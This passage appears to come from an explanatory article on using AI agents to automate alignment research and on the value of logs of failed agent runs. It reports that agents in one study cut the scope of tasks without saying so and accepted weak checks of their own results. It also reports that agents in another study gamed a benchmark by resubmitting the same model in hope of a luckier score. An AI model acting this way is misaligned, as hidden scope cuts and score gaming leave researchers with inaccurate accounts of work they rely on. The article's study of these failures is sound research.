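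Newer agents seem to have similar weaknesses. In *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), frontier agents tried to carry out follow-ups that scientists at US national laboratories had proposed to 15 of their own papers. The resulting papers were unreliable and incomplete. The agents accepted weak checks of their own results, rarely went back when an approach wasn't working, and reduced the scope of the task without saying so. Without a score to guide their search, they didn't reliably produce better papers by working longer.

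The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay that this problem will be worst in conceptual alignment research. He distinguishes tasks that aim to raise a measurable score, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual work that people can judge only by thinking about it. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks test the first kind. They leave out problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, so they don't cover Christiano's stories about hacked cameras. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field with few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback, and those experts disagree. The low agreement that Baig and colleagues found would make such experts' ratings a weak training signal.

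Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. He thinks automated empirical researchers could do a huge amount of work on better ways to evaluate research, which would then help to automate conceptual research. That seems plausible, since Faraday improved with a judge that agreed only modestly with people. But Falck and colleagues could compare Faraday's attempts with a hidden figure, and there is nothing similar for checking a new argument about how a future AI will behave.

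### A log of every attempt

Agents also leave a record that human researchers seldom leave. People who work with an agent type their plans and changes of mind into a conversation, and the software can save every command and result. Liu and colleagues built a tool that reads each session when it ends, extracts the decisions and dead ends, and notes whether the person or the AI suggested them. Such logs mostly record failures. In 24,008 agent runs on METR's RE-Bench tasks, Liu and colleagues found that failed runs accounted for 90.2 per cent of the cost.

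On five of those tasks, they tested whether a record of failures helps the next agent. Two agents received the same official solution and tried to improve on it. One also had a paper-style write-up, and the other had a record of what earlier agents had tried, with anything that beat the official solution removed. The agent with the record made a useful start sooner on all five tasks. On one of them, it had the key idea after 9 minutes, while the other agent took 395 minutes.

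The agent with the record finished ahead on only three of the five tasks. On one of the two it lost, the agent without the record proposed compressing the input, which the record never mentioned, while the agent with the record kept to a design that the record recommended. When Liu and colleagues repeated the two lost tasks with an older model, the agent with the record did better on both. Five tasks are too few to be sure, but a record of failures may help a weak researcher most and sometimes narrow the thinking of a strong one.

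Chen and colleagues made their agents describe each method in a short paper before seeing any results, much as in a Registered Report. A separate model rejected descriptions that omitted a detail needed to rerun the method. The study therefore has written accounts of 1,601 methods, most of which lost. Chen and colleagues also found in the logs that agents had cheated in 39 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score.

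Outsiders can read some of these records. Liu and colleagues used transcripts that METR collected, and the maintainers of CORE-Bench publish their agents' logs encrypted, with decryption instructions, probably to keep the answers out of training data. Companies have less reason to share, because a log of failed experiments would help a competitor avoid the same failures. Anthropic has refused to show a parliamentary committee its evidence on how much AI speeds up its research. If Ryan Greenblatt had used an agent for his unpublished study of "is" and "was", Redwood could look up the rules he has forgotten, but a student elsewhere could do so only if Redwood released the log.
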